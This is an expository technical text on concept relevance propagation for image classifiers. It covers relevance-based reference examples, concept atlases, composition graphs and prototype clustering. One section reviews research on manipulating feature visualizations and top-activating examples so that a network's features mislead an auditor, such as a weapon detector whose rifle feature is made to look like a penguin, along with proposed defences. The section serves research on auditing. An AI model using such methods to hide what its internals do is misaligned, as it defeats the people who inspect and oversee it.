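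For clusters, which are groups of positions in a layer with similar activations, joint relevance was only slightly better than removing the group. For channels, it was far better than the other three scores, but none of them was designed to detect interactions, so this was an easy comparison. It omitted CRP with conditions in two layers, which Achtibat and colleagues had already allowed for. This version of CRP computes the same joint relevance apart from the rescaling, so the correlation of 0.53 is also moderate evidence that CRP's "and" identifies real interactions between channels.

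## Finding examples that show what a channel is used for

A conditional map for channel 10 of the bird classifier shows where in the photograph the channel mattered. To learn what the channel stands for, a person has to look at other images, usually a few from the dataset that rank highest for the channel, and work out what they have in common. These images are called reference examples. Activation maximization ranks images by how strongly the channel responds to them. Achtibat and colleagues proposed relevance maximization, which ranks them by how much the channel contributed to a chosen output.

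### Two rankings

A convolutional channel has a value at every position, so a ranking first has to turn the grid into one number per image. Let $z_i(\mathbf{x})$ be the channel's activation at position $i$ for image $\mathbf{x}$, and $R_i(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta)$ its relevance there for the output named in $\theta$. Taking either the sum or the maximum gives four possible targets:

$$\mathcal{T}^{\text{act}}_{\text{sum}}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i z_i(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathcal{T}^{\text{act}}_{\text{max}}(\mathbf{x}) = \max_i z_i(\mathbf{x}),$$

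$$\mathcal{T}^{\text{rel}}_{\text{sum}}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i R_i(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta), \qquad \mathcal{T}^{\text{rel}}_{\text{max}}(\mathbf{x}) = \max_i R_i(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta).$$

The software computes the chosen target for every image in the dataset, sorts the images from highest to lowest and keeps the first $k$, often eight.

Summing a channel's activations over an image favours patterns that cover a lot of the image, while taking the maximum favours small, strong ones. Suppose a lawn activates a channel at 100 positions with a value of 1, and a bow tie activates it at 4 positions with a value of 5. The lawn ranks higher by the sum (100 to 20), and the bow tie ranks higher by the maximum (5 to 1). Achtibat and colleagues cite an earlier observation that the sum suits simple patterns such as textures and the maximum suits more complex ones, but nobody knows in advance which kind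 a channel detects.

Activation and relevance can differ because a strong response may have no effect in later layers. Suppose a later unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and its relevance equals its output. The proportional rule gives the relevance scores, and the dataset has two examples.

| Example | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
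| A | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Activation maximization selects A for $x_1$ because $x_1$ is 3 in A and only 2 in B. But the difference in A is −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so nothing $x_1$ detected is passed on. Relevance maximization selects B, where $x_1$ did raise the output.

The new ranking works less well for $x_2$. A comes first again, because $x_2$ has a relevance of 0 in A and −1 in B. Sorting from the bottom would bring up B, where $x_2$ lowered the output by 1. Yet $x_2$ has its largest effect in A, where the output would be 3 instead of 0 without it. LRP assigns no relevance to anything below an inactive unit, so relevance maximization cannot find the images in which a channel mattered by keeping a later unit switched off. It will therefore miss some images in which the channel was important, even if Achtibat and colleagues are right that relevance-based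 examples are guaranteed to play an important role in the decision.

Achtibat and colleagues compared activation and relevance in an intermediate layer of a ResNet. For a single, strongly activating neuron, the two had a correlation of 0.547 across images, so activation accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in relevance. The average activation and average relevance of all the neurons in one channel had a correlation of only 0.111, but this figure is less useful for judging how often the two rankings disagree, because it compares positions within a channel rather than images. Both numbers come from one layer of one network.

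### Cropping and masking

A whole photograph is often a poor reference example, because the channel may have responded to only a small part of it. The first remedy is to find the channel's most active or most relevant neuron and crop the image to its receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it. LRP can find this area with a backward pass that starts at that neuron and uses the flat rule in every layer. Every pixel with a score above zero is connected to the neuron, and a box around those pixels gives the crop. The box is narrower near the edge of a photograph, because part of the receptive field lies outside the image.

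In the upper layers, a receptive field can cover most of the image, so cropping to it may remove little. Achtibat and colleagues therefore compute a conditional map for the crop, starting from either the channel or a class output. They then smooth the map with a Gaussian filter and black out the parts of the crop that score below a threshold, for example 40 percent of the map's maximum.

These steps can change what people think a channel detects. One channel's top images included a bird with a bright red dot on its head and a drilling machine giving off a blue spark. The dot and the spark catch the eye, and the researchers admit being distracted by them. The cropped and masked versions showed the stripes on the bird's breast and the fine, hair-like sparks beside the machine. Another channel responded to red and orange. In one of its top images, a field of flowers, the map marked only some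 red pots near the bottom left corner.

The threshold also removes information. If a small spot scores 10 and a wide area of texture scores 3, a mask at 40 percent removes the texture, even if the texture's total relevance is much larger than the spot's. The masked picture will then make the channel look like a spot detector.

### Choosing the class and the image collection

By default, relevance maximization scores each image by how much the channel contributed to the image's correct class, so the top examples can be a confusing mixture of classes. Class-conditional selection instead fixes one output in $\theta$ and ranks images by how much the channel contributed to that output. The user can first find the classes the channel contributes to most on average, then look at a separate set of examples for each.

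Achtibat and colleagues did this for two channels in a late layer of VGG-16. Channel 457 contributed most to "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen", and the examples for these classes showed red berries, red stripes and the red skin on a hen's head. For channel 209, the classes were "thimble", "limpkin" (a speckled wading bird) and "chain mail", which have little in common except a regular pattern of dots.

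Activation maximization can only approximate a class-specific search by restricting it to images with a given label. Even then, a channel may respond strongly to a photograph labelled "hen" because of a red bucket in the background, or its activation may lower the score for "hen". Relevance maximization does not need labels, since LRP can start from any output for any image.

Relevance maximization also favors images that the network classifies with confidence. The backward pass starts from the logit, so an image with a logit of 20 has ten times as much relevance to distribute as one with a logit of 2. Achtibat and colleagues consider this an advantage because it keeps out images the network hardly recognizes. But the network's mistakes often happen on those images, so leaving them out makes the mistakes harder to study.

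The preference becomes a problem when the original dataset is too uniform. The top images for channels of the bird classifier were often birds of the same species, which share a beak, a colour and a plumage pattern all at once, and a viewer can't tell which of these the channel detects. Achtibat and colleagues added photographs of all kinds of objects from ImageNet. The only thing the new examples for channel 130 had in common was a texture of dots about three pixels wide, and for channel 10 it was a red spot. But a bird classifier gives low logits to most things that are not birds, so outside images rarely reach the top of the list. To correct for this, the researchers divide a channel's relevance by the total absolute relevance in its layer:

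$$R_{\text{norm}}(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta_c) = \frac{R(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta_c)}{\sum_k |R_k(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta_c)|}.$$

Suppose a channel has a relevance of 2 out of a total of 25 for a photograph of a bird, and 1 out of 4 for a photograph of a ladybird. The bird ranks first without normalization, but the ladybird ranks first with it, because its share is 0.25 and the bird's is 0.08. Normalization removes the effect of the network's confidence on the ranking, so an image for which the network found almost no evidence can rank first. Achtibat and colleagues advise caution when using normalized relevance to rank unlabelled images for a class.

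What a channel seems to detect depends partly on which images the researcher searched. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) makes this point about readings of neurons in general, describing a reading as a distribution of values over a population of inputs that somebody chose. If the population is a handful of hand-written inputs, the result depends on unstated choices. A sample of real data holds nothing fixed and may overlap with the training data. Adding ImageNet to a set of bird photographs changes the population, so a careful researcher would state which population a channel's description is based on.

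### What the first comparisons found

The most detailed example in the 2022 paper is channel 350 in one of the last convolutional layers of VGG-16. Eight of the ten classes that activated it most strongly on average were vehicles, such as ambulances, minibuses and fire trucks, and the other two were bananas and artichokes. A viewer would conclude from the top images that the channel detects both brightly coloured cars and fruit and vegetables with a coarse surface.

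The top three classes for channel 350 by relevance were "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". The images were mostly grey, and the coarse pattern was useful mainly for recognizing reptile skin. The channel was the second most relevant in its layer for the top-ranked alligator photograph, with 5.1 percent of the total absolute relevance. It ranked 27th, with 0.8 percent, for the ambulance photograph that activated it most.

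Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the channel made no significant contribution to the ambulance prediction. That seems a little strong, because the layer has 512 channels and the average channel's share is about 0.2 percent. The two sets of examples are also more alike than the contrast between ambulances and alligators suggests, since a limousine is a car and both sets contain coarse textures. Choosing examples by relevance did show that bright colour hardly mattered and that the texture was mainly evidence for reptiles.

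Similarly, channel 361 of another VGG-16 network responds to thin white lines in general, but it is most relevant for images with written characters, including watermarks.

Two channels in the first layer of the bird classifier provide a better test, because first-layer weights apply directly to pixel colours and are easy to interpret. Channels 38 and 55 both seemed to detect green when judged by the examples that activated them most, but the examples where channel 55 was most relevant suggested that the model used it for yellow. The weights showed that both channels respond to green light, but red suppresses channel 38 and blue suppresses channel 55. Yellow light is a mixture of red and green without blue, so it suppresses only channel 38. When the researchers added red to a plain green patch, the activation of channel 38 fell sharply and that of channel 55 hardly changed. The relevance-based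 examples had therefore revealed a real property of channel 55 that was not visible in the activation-based ones. The activation-based examples were also accurate, since pure green does activate channel 55 very strongly.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested how much the choice between sum and maximum affects the examples. For channel 323 of VGG-16, three of the four targets produced sea scenes, while maximum activation produced mostly the legs of long-haired dogs. For channel 126, three targets produced bow ties and neckties, while summed activation produced round orange things. They also measured the overlap between example sets for all channels in every convolutional layer of VGG-16, with 8 and with 32 examples per channel. Switching between sum and maximum changed the relevance-based sets less than the activation-based ones. Activation-based and relevance-based sets overlapped most when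 both used the sum, but their average overlap was still below 0.3. All overlaps were low in the early layers, but this is weak evidence that the sets show different patterns. If a channel detects red stripes, for example, thousands of images contain some, so two sets can show the same pattern without having an image in common.

### Are relevance-based examples better?

These comparisons establish that the two methods choose different images, but they are weaker evidence that relevance chooses better ones. Achtibat and colleagues call the dog legs for channel 323 misleading because the channel is most relevant for classes such as "scuba diver" and "tiger shark". But that argument is circular, because it uses relevance to judge a comparison between relevance and activation. The dog legs did produce the highest activation, so anyone who wants to know everything that can activate the channel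 needs to see them.

Stability has the same weakness, since a method that returned the first eight images in the dataset for every channel would be perfectly stable and useless. Relevance may also be stable partly because an image with a very high logit, meaning a confident prediction, tends to rank higher under both the sum and the maximum. Only the two colour channels can be checked against an outside standard, and they are in a layer where the concepts are unusually simple. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both kinds of examples.

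A few top examples can also miss other uses of a channel, whichever score is used to rank them. If a channel contributes strongly to "strawberry" and moderately to fifty other classes, the top eight images may all be strawberries. Class-conditional selection helps if the user looks at enough classes. When a channel has several unrelated uses, the user may need to split it into separate parts.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly criticized top-activation examples rather than comparing them with relevance-based ones. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that real images can only show what the dataset contains, and that several images with high activation may not give a coherent summary. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticizes studies that ask people whether a written description fits a neuron's top inputs, because these studies don't test weaker activations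 or check whether other inputs that fit the description also activate the neuron. The paper proposes measuring the correlation between description and activation over all inputs. Its criticism applies equally to relevance-based examples, because a viewer who sees eight alligators cannot know how the channel behaves on the 500th image in the ranking.

A simple improvement is to look further down the list of examples. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes two ways to choose the text examples that an automatic system uses to describe a feature inside a language model. The first takes the examples with the highest activations, and earlier work suggests that using more than five or ten brings little improvement. The second stores the top 1,000 and draws 15 at random, which should give a broader picture of what the feature responds to. Examples ranked by relevance could be sampled in the same way.

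In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of whether examples mislead. They take the 20 images that activate a neuron most, crop them to the active region and group similar crops, so that a neuron with several uses gets several groups. A vision-language model then proposes a concept for each group. An image generator produces new pictures of that concept, and the researchers measure how often these pictures activate the neuron strongly.

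For one neuron in a ResNet-18, the top images made "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" look equally plausible as its concept. New pictures of curly coats activated the neuron at a rate of 98 percent, but new pictures of beards did so at only 26 percent. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, concepts from earlier methods had average rates between 45 and 58 percent, compared with 86 percent for the new method. Part of that gain comes from discarding concepts that fail the same test used to score the method. The low rates of the earlier methods are the more important result, because they mean that pictures of the proposed concept often failed to activate the neuron.

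This test could be adapted for relevance maximization. For channel 350, a researcher could generate new pictures of grey reptile skin and of colourful cars, and measure the channel's relevance for each. Ji and colleagues did not include relevance maximization in their comparison, and they measured only what activates a neuron, so a high activation rate for "car" would not contradict the finding that the channel is mainly useful for reptiles.

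### Generated pictures and how to fake them

Activation maximization doesn't need a dataset. In a technique called feature visualization, a program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise a channel's activation. Achtibat and colleagues chose real images instead, citing user studies in which people found generated pictures more abstract and harder to interpret.

A high score does not guarantee a clear picture here either. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) generated pictures for a model that predicts brain responses, including those of an area known to react to faces. Of several runs for that area, the one with the highest activation did not clearly produce the most face-like picture. The paper recommends choosing representative pictures by eye. This gives clearer pictures, but a researcher who expects faces will naturally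 choose the picture that looks most like a face.

*VITAL* (2025) uses relevance when generating images, to keep out features that are irrelevant to the neuron under study, such as typical backgrounds. Ordinary activation maximization does nothing to exclude these features. *VITAL* weights the activations of intermediate channels by their LRP relevance for that neuron and generates an image whose weighted activations resemble those of real images.

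Generated pictures have a more serious problem, which is that the maker of a network can control them. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a small circuit that makes a unit for feathers look like a unit for donuts. Let $F$ be the activation of the feather unit and $D$ that of the donut unit. An added classifier gives $E = 1$ for a natural photograph and $E = 0$ for a generated picture. With a very large constant $k$, the new unit in effect computes

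$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E)).$$

On photographs, the first term is zero and the unit responds to feathers. During feature visualization, the second term is zero and the resulting image is a donut. When the researchers did this to the whole last layer of an Inception network, its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. They used a different method on a ResNet-50 to make feature visualization produce nearly the same picture for all 512 units of a layer, with no change in accuracy.

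Inspecting the architecture would reveal the extra units, and most people who study a network have no reason to suspect its maker. The result for ordinary networks is therefore more worrying. Geirhos and colleagues compared the units activated by generated pictures with those activated by photographs of the same class, and found that the network processes the two largely along different paths. They also proved that feature visualization can be reliable only for a very small set of functions, which the user would already have to know a great deal about. They still consider it a useful tool, and hope for networks whose structure makes it more reliable.

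A later attack does without extra units. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, retrain a network slightly so that, on the route from the starting noise $q$ to a picture $q^t$ of the attacker's choice, the activation has the form

$$C - \frac{\gamma}{2} \lVert q^t - q \rVert^2.$$

The direction of steepest increase then always points at the chosen picture. Each step of size $\epsilon$ multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - \epsilon\gamma$. If that factor is 0.9, about half a percent of the distance is left after 50 steps. A second training term keeps activations on real images close to their original values. The proof covers only the simplest form of feature visualization, but the attack also worked, less perfectly, on versions that people use in practice.

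In their main example, they trained a weapon detector on data that labeled every assault rifle "non-weapon", so the detector let assault rifles through. The attack changed the visualization of the responsible feature from a rifle to a penguin, but the feature still detected rifles perfectly and the detector still let them through. An auditor could use LRP to find, correctly, that this feature contributed strongly to "non-weapon", and then wrongly conclude from the visualization that the detector had detected a penguin.

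Bareeva and colleagues propose looking at real images as a simple defence. Of the 100 test images that activated the rifle feature most, none showed a penguin. The overlap between the top 100 before and after the attack, measured as shared images divided by all images in either set, was 0.84. For a "wolf spider" unit in a ResNet-50, which they had made to look like a Dalmatian, the overlap was 0.56. A Dalmatian ranked first for that unit, but it was the only one in the top 100. This is a good argument for using real images as reference examples, as CRP does.

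However, an attacker can also change which real images come first. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained AlexNet, an older image classifier, to suppress the top ten images of every channel in its last convolutional layer. In the channels they show, images of different subjects almost completely replaced the original top five, while the model's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. These new examples could still be accurate, since retraining had changed the channels themselves. A second attack pushed photographs of goldfish to the top of every channel in the layer, and in many channels goldfish made up some or all of the top ten. Further down, the order of the images stayed fairly similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.65 between the old and new rankings. After this attack,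 the top examples were nearly useless as a guide to what the channels did on most images.

The generated pictures hardly changed in these attacks. One channel's top images were mostly goldfish, but its generated picture still suggested cats. Comparing the generated pictures with the top images would therefore have exposed this manipulation, just as it exposes the one by Bareeva and colleagues. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) introduced an attack that avoids this detection by changing both at once. Bareeva and colleagues reply that this attack preserves the network's accuracy but does not explicitly preserve its internal activations, so it may change how the network works instead of only disguising it.

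None of these researchers attacked a ranking by relevance. Such a ranking might be harder to manipulate, because an image of a goldfish that activates every channel still has a low logit for "ambulance", which leaves little relevance to distribute for that class. But Nanfack and colleagues cite earlier work that used the same kind of retraining to change attribution heatmaps without loss of accuracy, and relevance maximization also depends on attribution scores.

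## Mapping concepts over image regions, classes and datasets

A concept atlas divides an image into regions and colours each region by the channel with the most relevance there. The original version, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced with CRP, maps one photograph for one class output, so it shows which concepts the network used where. To find out which concepts drive a class in general, a researcher has to collect relevance scores from many predictions and average or cluster them.

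### Building a concept atlas

The software starts by cutting the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It then runs CRP once per channel, starting from the class output, and adds up each conditional map inside each superpixel. For superpixel $\mathcal{I}_k$ this gives one relevance score per channel $c$, and the software sorts the channels from the highest score to the lowest:

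$$\mathcal{B}_k = \operatorname{argsort}_c^{\text{desc}} \; R_{\mathcal{I}_k}(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta_c).$$

Each channel has its own colour. The superpixel is filled with the colour of the first channel on the list and overlaid with dots in the colour of the second.

The atlas for the Northern Flicker uses five channels from a middle layer of the bird classifier. The channels the researchers named "red spot" and "black eyes" were the most relevant at the head, and two channels for dots were the most relevant over most of the upper body. "Red spot" was also the second most relevant channel in the tail, where the network detected a red stripe. The ordinary heatmap highlighted the head, but summing relevance over the whole image showed that the dotted texture contributed most to this prediction.

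An atlas shows only the top channels, and a top channel can have a small share of the relevance. In the atlas of a tabby cat, a channel for cat-like heads and fur ranked first or second in most parts of the image with only 5.8 percent of the total relevance. Similar channels can also split a concept between them. If two channels for dots each have a relevance of 3 in a region and a channel for red spots has 4, the region gets the colour of the red-spot channel, although the dot channels contributed 6 together. Channels that lowered the class score hardly ever appear, because the atlas ranks channels from the highest relevance down.

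The published atlases compare only five or nine channels, so a concept's absence from an atlas is weak evidence that the network didn't use it. VGG-16 classified a photograph of a man standing in water as "swimming trunk", and the five most relevant channels in one layer corresponded to his upper body, skin and hair and to the water. Achtibat and colleagues took this as a sign of unreliability because none of the five seemed to concern the trunks themselves. But one of the layer's other 507 channels may well respond to trunks. In their atlas of a hedge maze, the five channels covered the paths and the grassy texture of the hedges, but the ordinary heatmap also marked trees at the top and two corners of the picture, so other channels must have contributed there.

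### The cutoff for weak regions

To make atlases easier to read, Achtibat and colleagues leave out regions with little relevance per pixel. They divide the relevance in each superpixel by its number of pixels to get a density, and keep the superpixel only if its density is at least one tenth of the highest density in the image:

$$d_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}_k|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}_k} R_i, \qquad \text{keep } k \text{ if } d_k \geq 0.1 \, \max_m d_m.$$

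They use density because, in their view, a cutoff on plain relevance would be more likely to hide concepts that matter a lot but are spread over a wide area. For superpixels, a cutoff on density can be the one that hides them. Suppose an eye covers 4 pixels and has a relevance of 8, and a patch of plumage covers 100 pixels and has a relevance of 10. The densities are 2 and 0.1, so a cutoff at one tenth of the highest density is 0.2 and hides the plumage, although it has more relevance than the eye. A cutoff at one tenth of the highest sum would be 1 and would keep both. The density rule does protect small, concentrated regions. If the plumage had a relevance of 100, a cutoff on sums would hide the eye, and the density rule would keep both.

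Their argument makes more sense for their other kind of atlas, which colours every pixel separately. There they estimate density by smoothing the relevance with a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 4.7 pixels. Smoothing flattens small bright spots, which lowers the maximum and therefore the cutoff. If the eye and the plumage were squares, their smoothed peaks would be about 0.06 and 0.05, so both would pass the cutoff. Single-pixel atlases also show finer detail, but they become noisy when the conditional maps are grainy or many channels compete.

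The published atlases mainly colour the object when the cutoff is on, and also colour the background when it is off. The cutoff should therefore be off when checking whether a network uses the background.

### Run times

Achtibat and colleagues timed each step on a VGG-16 with batch normalization, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and all 13 convolutional layers.

| Step | GeForce GTX 1080 Ti | Titan RTX |
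| --- | --- | --- |
| Find reference examples for all channels (once per network) | 27 min | 21 min |
| Crop and mask the examples (once per network) | 50 min | 28 min |
| Score all channels and map the most relevant ones (per image) | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| Map all 512 channels of one layer (per image) | 11.6 s | 8 s |

Preprocessing took 77 minutes on the slower card and 49 on the faster one. A complete atlas of 512 maps then took about 10 seconds, and most atlases take less time because they need only some of the maps. Both cards date from before 2020, and the researchers had not fully optimized their code, so the computation required is no obstacle to making atlases for a network of this size.

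### A table of regions and channels

A user can also pick a region first and then use the regional scores to look up its channels. In a photograph of a white stork, Achtibat and colleagues found that the three most relevant channels at the beak responded to red or orange, while the top three at the wing responded to parallel lines, fine lines and a woolly texture. To rank the channels, they first had to compute a conditional map for every candidate.

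*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, from November 2026, arranges such scores in a table with one row per channel and one column per region. A simplified table for a photograph of a dog might look like this:

| Channel | Head | Body | Background | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fur | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Snout | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Grass | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
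| Total | 6 | 7 | 3 | 16 |

The row for fur is a coarse conditional map showing that three quarters of that channel's relevance came from the body. The column for the head shows that two thirds of the head's relevance passed through the snout channel. Each column total is the ordinary heatmap's sum over that region, and each row total is the relevance of that channel.

The paper presents the column reading as the question that CRP leaves open, though the stork example had already answered it for two regions. Its real advance is a faster calculation, with one forward pass per region instead of one backward pass per channel. Every pixel inside the region starts with the value 1 and everything else, including the biases, with 0. Each neuron $v$ then takes the average of the values below it, weighted by the LRP shares:

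$$p_v = \sum_u \frac{(z_{uv})^+}{\sum_h (z_{hv})^+} \, p_u, \qquad R_v^{\mathcal{I}} = R_v \, p_v.$$

The result $p_v$ is the fraction of the neuron's evidence that lies in the region $\mathcal{I}$. Multiplying $p_v$ by the neuron's relevance gives the neuron's entry in the table, and summing these entries over positions gives the entry for the whole channel. For three regions and 512 channels, filling the table takes three forward passes and one ordinary backward pass.

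The fractions make sense only if no share is negative. The paper therefore used the z-plus rule, along with a variant that gives each neuron its own balance between positive and negative contributions, to analyse VGG-16 on 200 photographs of cats and dogs. Annotations in the dataset separated the head, the body and the background. With z-plus, the median photograph gave these results:

- The head covered 21 percent of the image and received 51 percent of the pixel relevance. Per unit of area, it got 2.5 times as much relevance as the body.
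- Half of the head's evidence passed through 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. In the last layer of the block before it, the number was 65.
- The ten channels that carried most of the head's evidence drew 76 percent of their own evidence from the head.
- Three of those ten were also among the ten leading channels for the body.

The variant rule gave a similar picture, with 31 channels for half of the head's evidence and two shared channels.

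The paper concludes that largely different channels carry evidence from the head and the body. That is a fair description, but the two sets of ten still share three channels, far more than the average of 0.2 for two random selections of ten out of 512. Some channels evidently respond to the animal as a whole. The 76 percent figure is also less striking than it looks, because the ten channels were selected for carrying evidence from the head.

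A more serious limitation is the z-plus rule, whose maps hardly depend on the class. On 50 other photographs, the paper compared the z-plus heatmaps for VGG-16's top two classes, and the pixel rankings had a correlation of 1.00. The table probably shows which channels detect something in a pet's head, but it is much weaker evidence about why the network predicted one breed over another. The paper also notes that the shares are not a causal test of the channels.

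The same paper introduces a propagation rule called Sinkhorn relevance propagation, but did not use it for the head and body experiment. The rule searches for the flow of relevance that stays closest to the forward activations across all layers at once. It took 22 seconds per image, compared with 0.16 seconds for z-plus, and scored lower on a test that blurred image patches in order of relevance (0.329 against 0.431, where higher is better).

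### Concept composition graphs

A channel in an upper layer gets its input from channels in the layers below, and these can help to explain what it detects. A concept composition graph starts from one channel, finds the lower channels that received most of its relevance, and repeats the search from each of those. For a channel $j$ and a channel $i$ in the layer below, the strength of the link is the relevance that passed from any position in $j$ to any position in $i$:

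$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_{u,v} \sum_{p,q} R_{(u,v,i) \leftarrow (p,q,j)}.$$

The main example is channel 102 in one of the last layers of VGG-16, whose reference examples suggested the name "animal on branch". For a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, Achtibat and colleagues traced the channel's relevance down through two layers and kept the two most relevant channels at each step. Some of these lower channels responded to horizontal wood and to brown, knobby surfaces, and others to colourful feathers and threads. Channel 102 therefore combined evidence for the branch and the plumage in this photograph. The resulting graph of channels is specific to this prediction, and a squirrel on a branch might activate channel 102 through different lower channels.

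A single backward pass is not enough to draw such a graph. Suppose the starting channel has a relevance of 10 and passes 6 to channel A and 4 to channel B. In the layer below those, channels C and D receive the following amounts:

| Relevance passed on by | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| Both, in one backward pass | 6 | 4 |

After one pass, the software knows only the bottom row, which fits many different graphs. To separate the branches, it runs another pass with only the starting channel and A in the condition set, and then one with only the starting channel and B. The first pass is enough to find A and B, so this graph takes three passes. A graph that keeps $k$ channels at each step and follows every branch down $d$ layers needs

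$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{d-1}$$

passes. With three channels per step and four layers, that is 40. Keeping only a few channels per step limits the cost, but it is also the greedy search that Xiong and colleagues criticized for missing strong routes that begin at a weaker channel.

Composition graphs can show that a channel is less specific than its name suggests. Channel 19, "animal in dry grassland", was relevant when VGG-16 recognized a leopard, and its conditional map covered both the leopard and the plants behind it. The most important channels in lower layers responded to leaves, grass and straw, and another responded to spots. The network seems to have used the leopard's habitat as part of the evidence, which a user might not have guessed from a map centred on the animal.

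*ConceptFlow* (2025) looks for pathways between concepts across many images. It measures each filter's attention to a set of predefined concepts, then links concepts in different layers whose attention rises and falls together from image to image. This can reveal regularities that no single graph would show. But attention to two concepts can also rise and fall together because they often appear in the same photographs, even if neither feeds into the other, whereas relevance at least follows connections that exist in the network.

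### Which classes use a channel

The simplest way to get from single predictions to classes is to average. Let $\mathcal{X}_y$ be a set of images for class $y$, usually the ones with that label. The average use of channel $c$ for the class is

$$\bar{R}_{c,y} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}_y|} \sum_{\mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{X}_y} R(\mathbf{x} \mid \{y, c\}).$$

Sorting the classes by this number shows what the network uses a channel for. Channel 126 of VGG-16, for example, was most relevant on average for "bow tie", "neck brace", "suit", "military uniform" and "academic robe", most of which involve something distinctive at the neck. The same kind of search has found a watermark in several classes. Repeating the calculation for every channel and class gives a table of classes and concepts for the whole network.

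A channel's average relevance does not show how often the network uses that channel. An average of 1 can mean that every image had a relevance of 1, or that one image in a hundred had a relevance of 100 and the others had none. Classes with high logits also get higher averages unless the researcher normalizes the scores first.

A concept with a high average importance for a class may not separate that class from another. If fur contributes 4.0 to "husky" and 3.9 to "wolf", it is important for both but nearly useless for telling them apart. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) attributes the difference between two logits, so fur would get a score of 0.1. The method also breaks the score down by logit, which shows whether a concept supported both classes, supported only one, or raised one and lowered the other. In experiments on pairs of ImageNet classes, this provided information that ordinary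 concept importance missed. However, the method finds a new set of concepts for every class, so its results do not fit into one table for all classes.

A channel can also look relevant by chance. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* adds a statistical test to CRP to address this. For each stretch of zebrafish DNA, the researchers compute every unit's relevance for each cell type, then subtract the unit's average over all the types, so a unit that contributes equally to every cell type scores zero. They then use the scores of all the other units in the layer to predict both the unit's scores and the measured accessibility of the DNA. If the errors of these two predictions are correlated, the unit's relevance contains information about differences between cell types that the other units lack.

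Two nearly identical units would both fail this test, because each makes the other redundant. The procedure therefore groups units with correlated scores into a tree of clusters. It tests the whole layer first and moves down to smaller clusters only where the larger one passes. A cluster $C$ in a layer of $M$ units gets the corrected p-value

$$p_C^{\text{adj}} = \min\left(1, \; p_C \, \frac{M}{|C|}\right).$$

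At a significance level of 5 percent in a layer of 512 units, a cluster of 128 needs a p-value of at most 0.0125, while a single unit needs one of at most about 0.0001. If the individual tests are valid, the chance of one or more false findings in the layer is at most 5 percent. The clusters that passed in the DNA network contained units for known regulatory patterns, and the cell types in which the network used them agreed with earlier biological research. None of the image studies described here applied a comparable test, so their class rankings are best read as exploratory.

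### Clustering predictions into strategies

An average also merges different ways of recognizing the same class. A network may identify some flamingos by their colour and others by their shape against the water, and the average might not describe any actual prediction. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) proposed Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) to separate such cases. Heydari and colleagues, who explain segmentation and detection models, describe PCX as a way to summarize a model's behaviour across a dataset.

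PCX computes a relevance vector for every training image of a class and scales it so that the absolute values add up to 1. It then fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the vectors as a set of overlapping clusters. For class $k$, the density at a relevance vector $\boldsymbol{\nu}$ is

$$p^k(\boldsymbol{\nu}) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k \, \mathcal{N}(\boldsymbol{\nu}; \boldsymbol{\mu}_i^k, \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_i^k), \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i^k = 1.$$

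Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}_i^k$ is the centre of cluster $i$, and $\lambda_i^k$ is its weight. The covariance matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_i^k$ describes how much each channel varies within the cluster and which channels vary together. Dreyer and colleagues call each centre a prototype and treat it as a prediction strategy. Since a centre is a list of numbers, they illustrate it with the training image whose relevance vector is closest to it.

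For a new prediction, PCX computes the logarithm of $p^k(\boldsymbol{\nu})$. A low value means that the network has used its concepts in an unusual way for this class. The difference $\boldsymbol{\nu} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_i^k$ then shows which concepts are responsible. Suppose the prototype and a new photograph have these scores, in percent, on three of their channels:

| Concept | Prototype | New photograph | Difference |
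| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feathers | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Red colour | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| Water | 10 | 30 | +20 |

Dreyer and colleagues found that, for a photograph of a rather pale flamingo, the network relied less than usual on red and more on water. The photograph's likelihood was slightly below the normal range, and its closest prototype represented flamingos standing in water.

Whether a difference of 20 points is unusual depends on the covariance matrix. If the relevance of red varies widely among flamingos, a low value is not unusual. If the relevance of red and the relevance of feathers almost always rise together, a photograph with high relevance for red and low relevance for feathers gets a low likelihood, even if both values are within their usual ranges.

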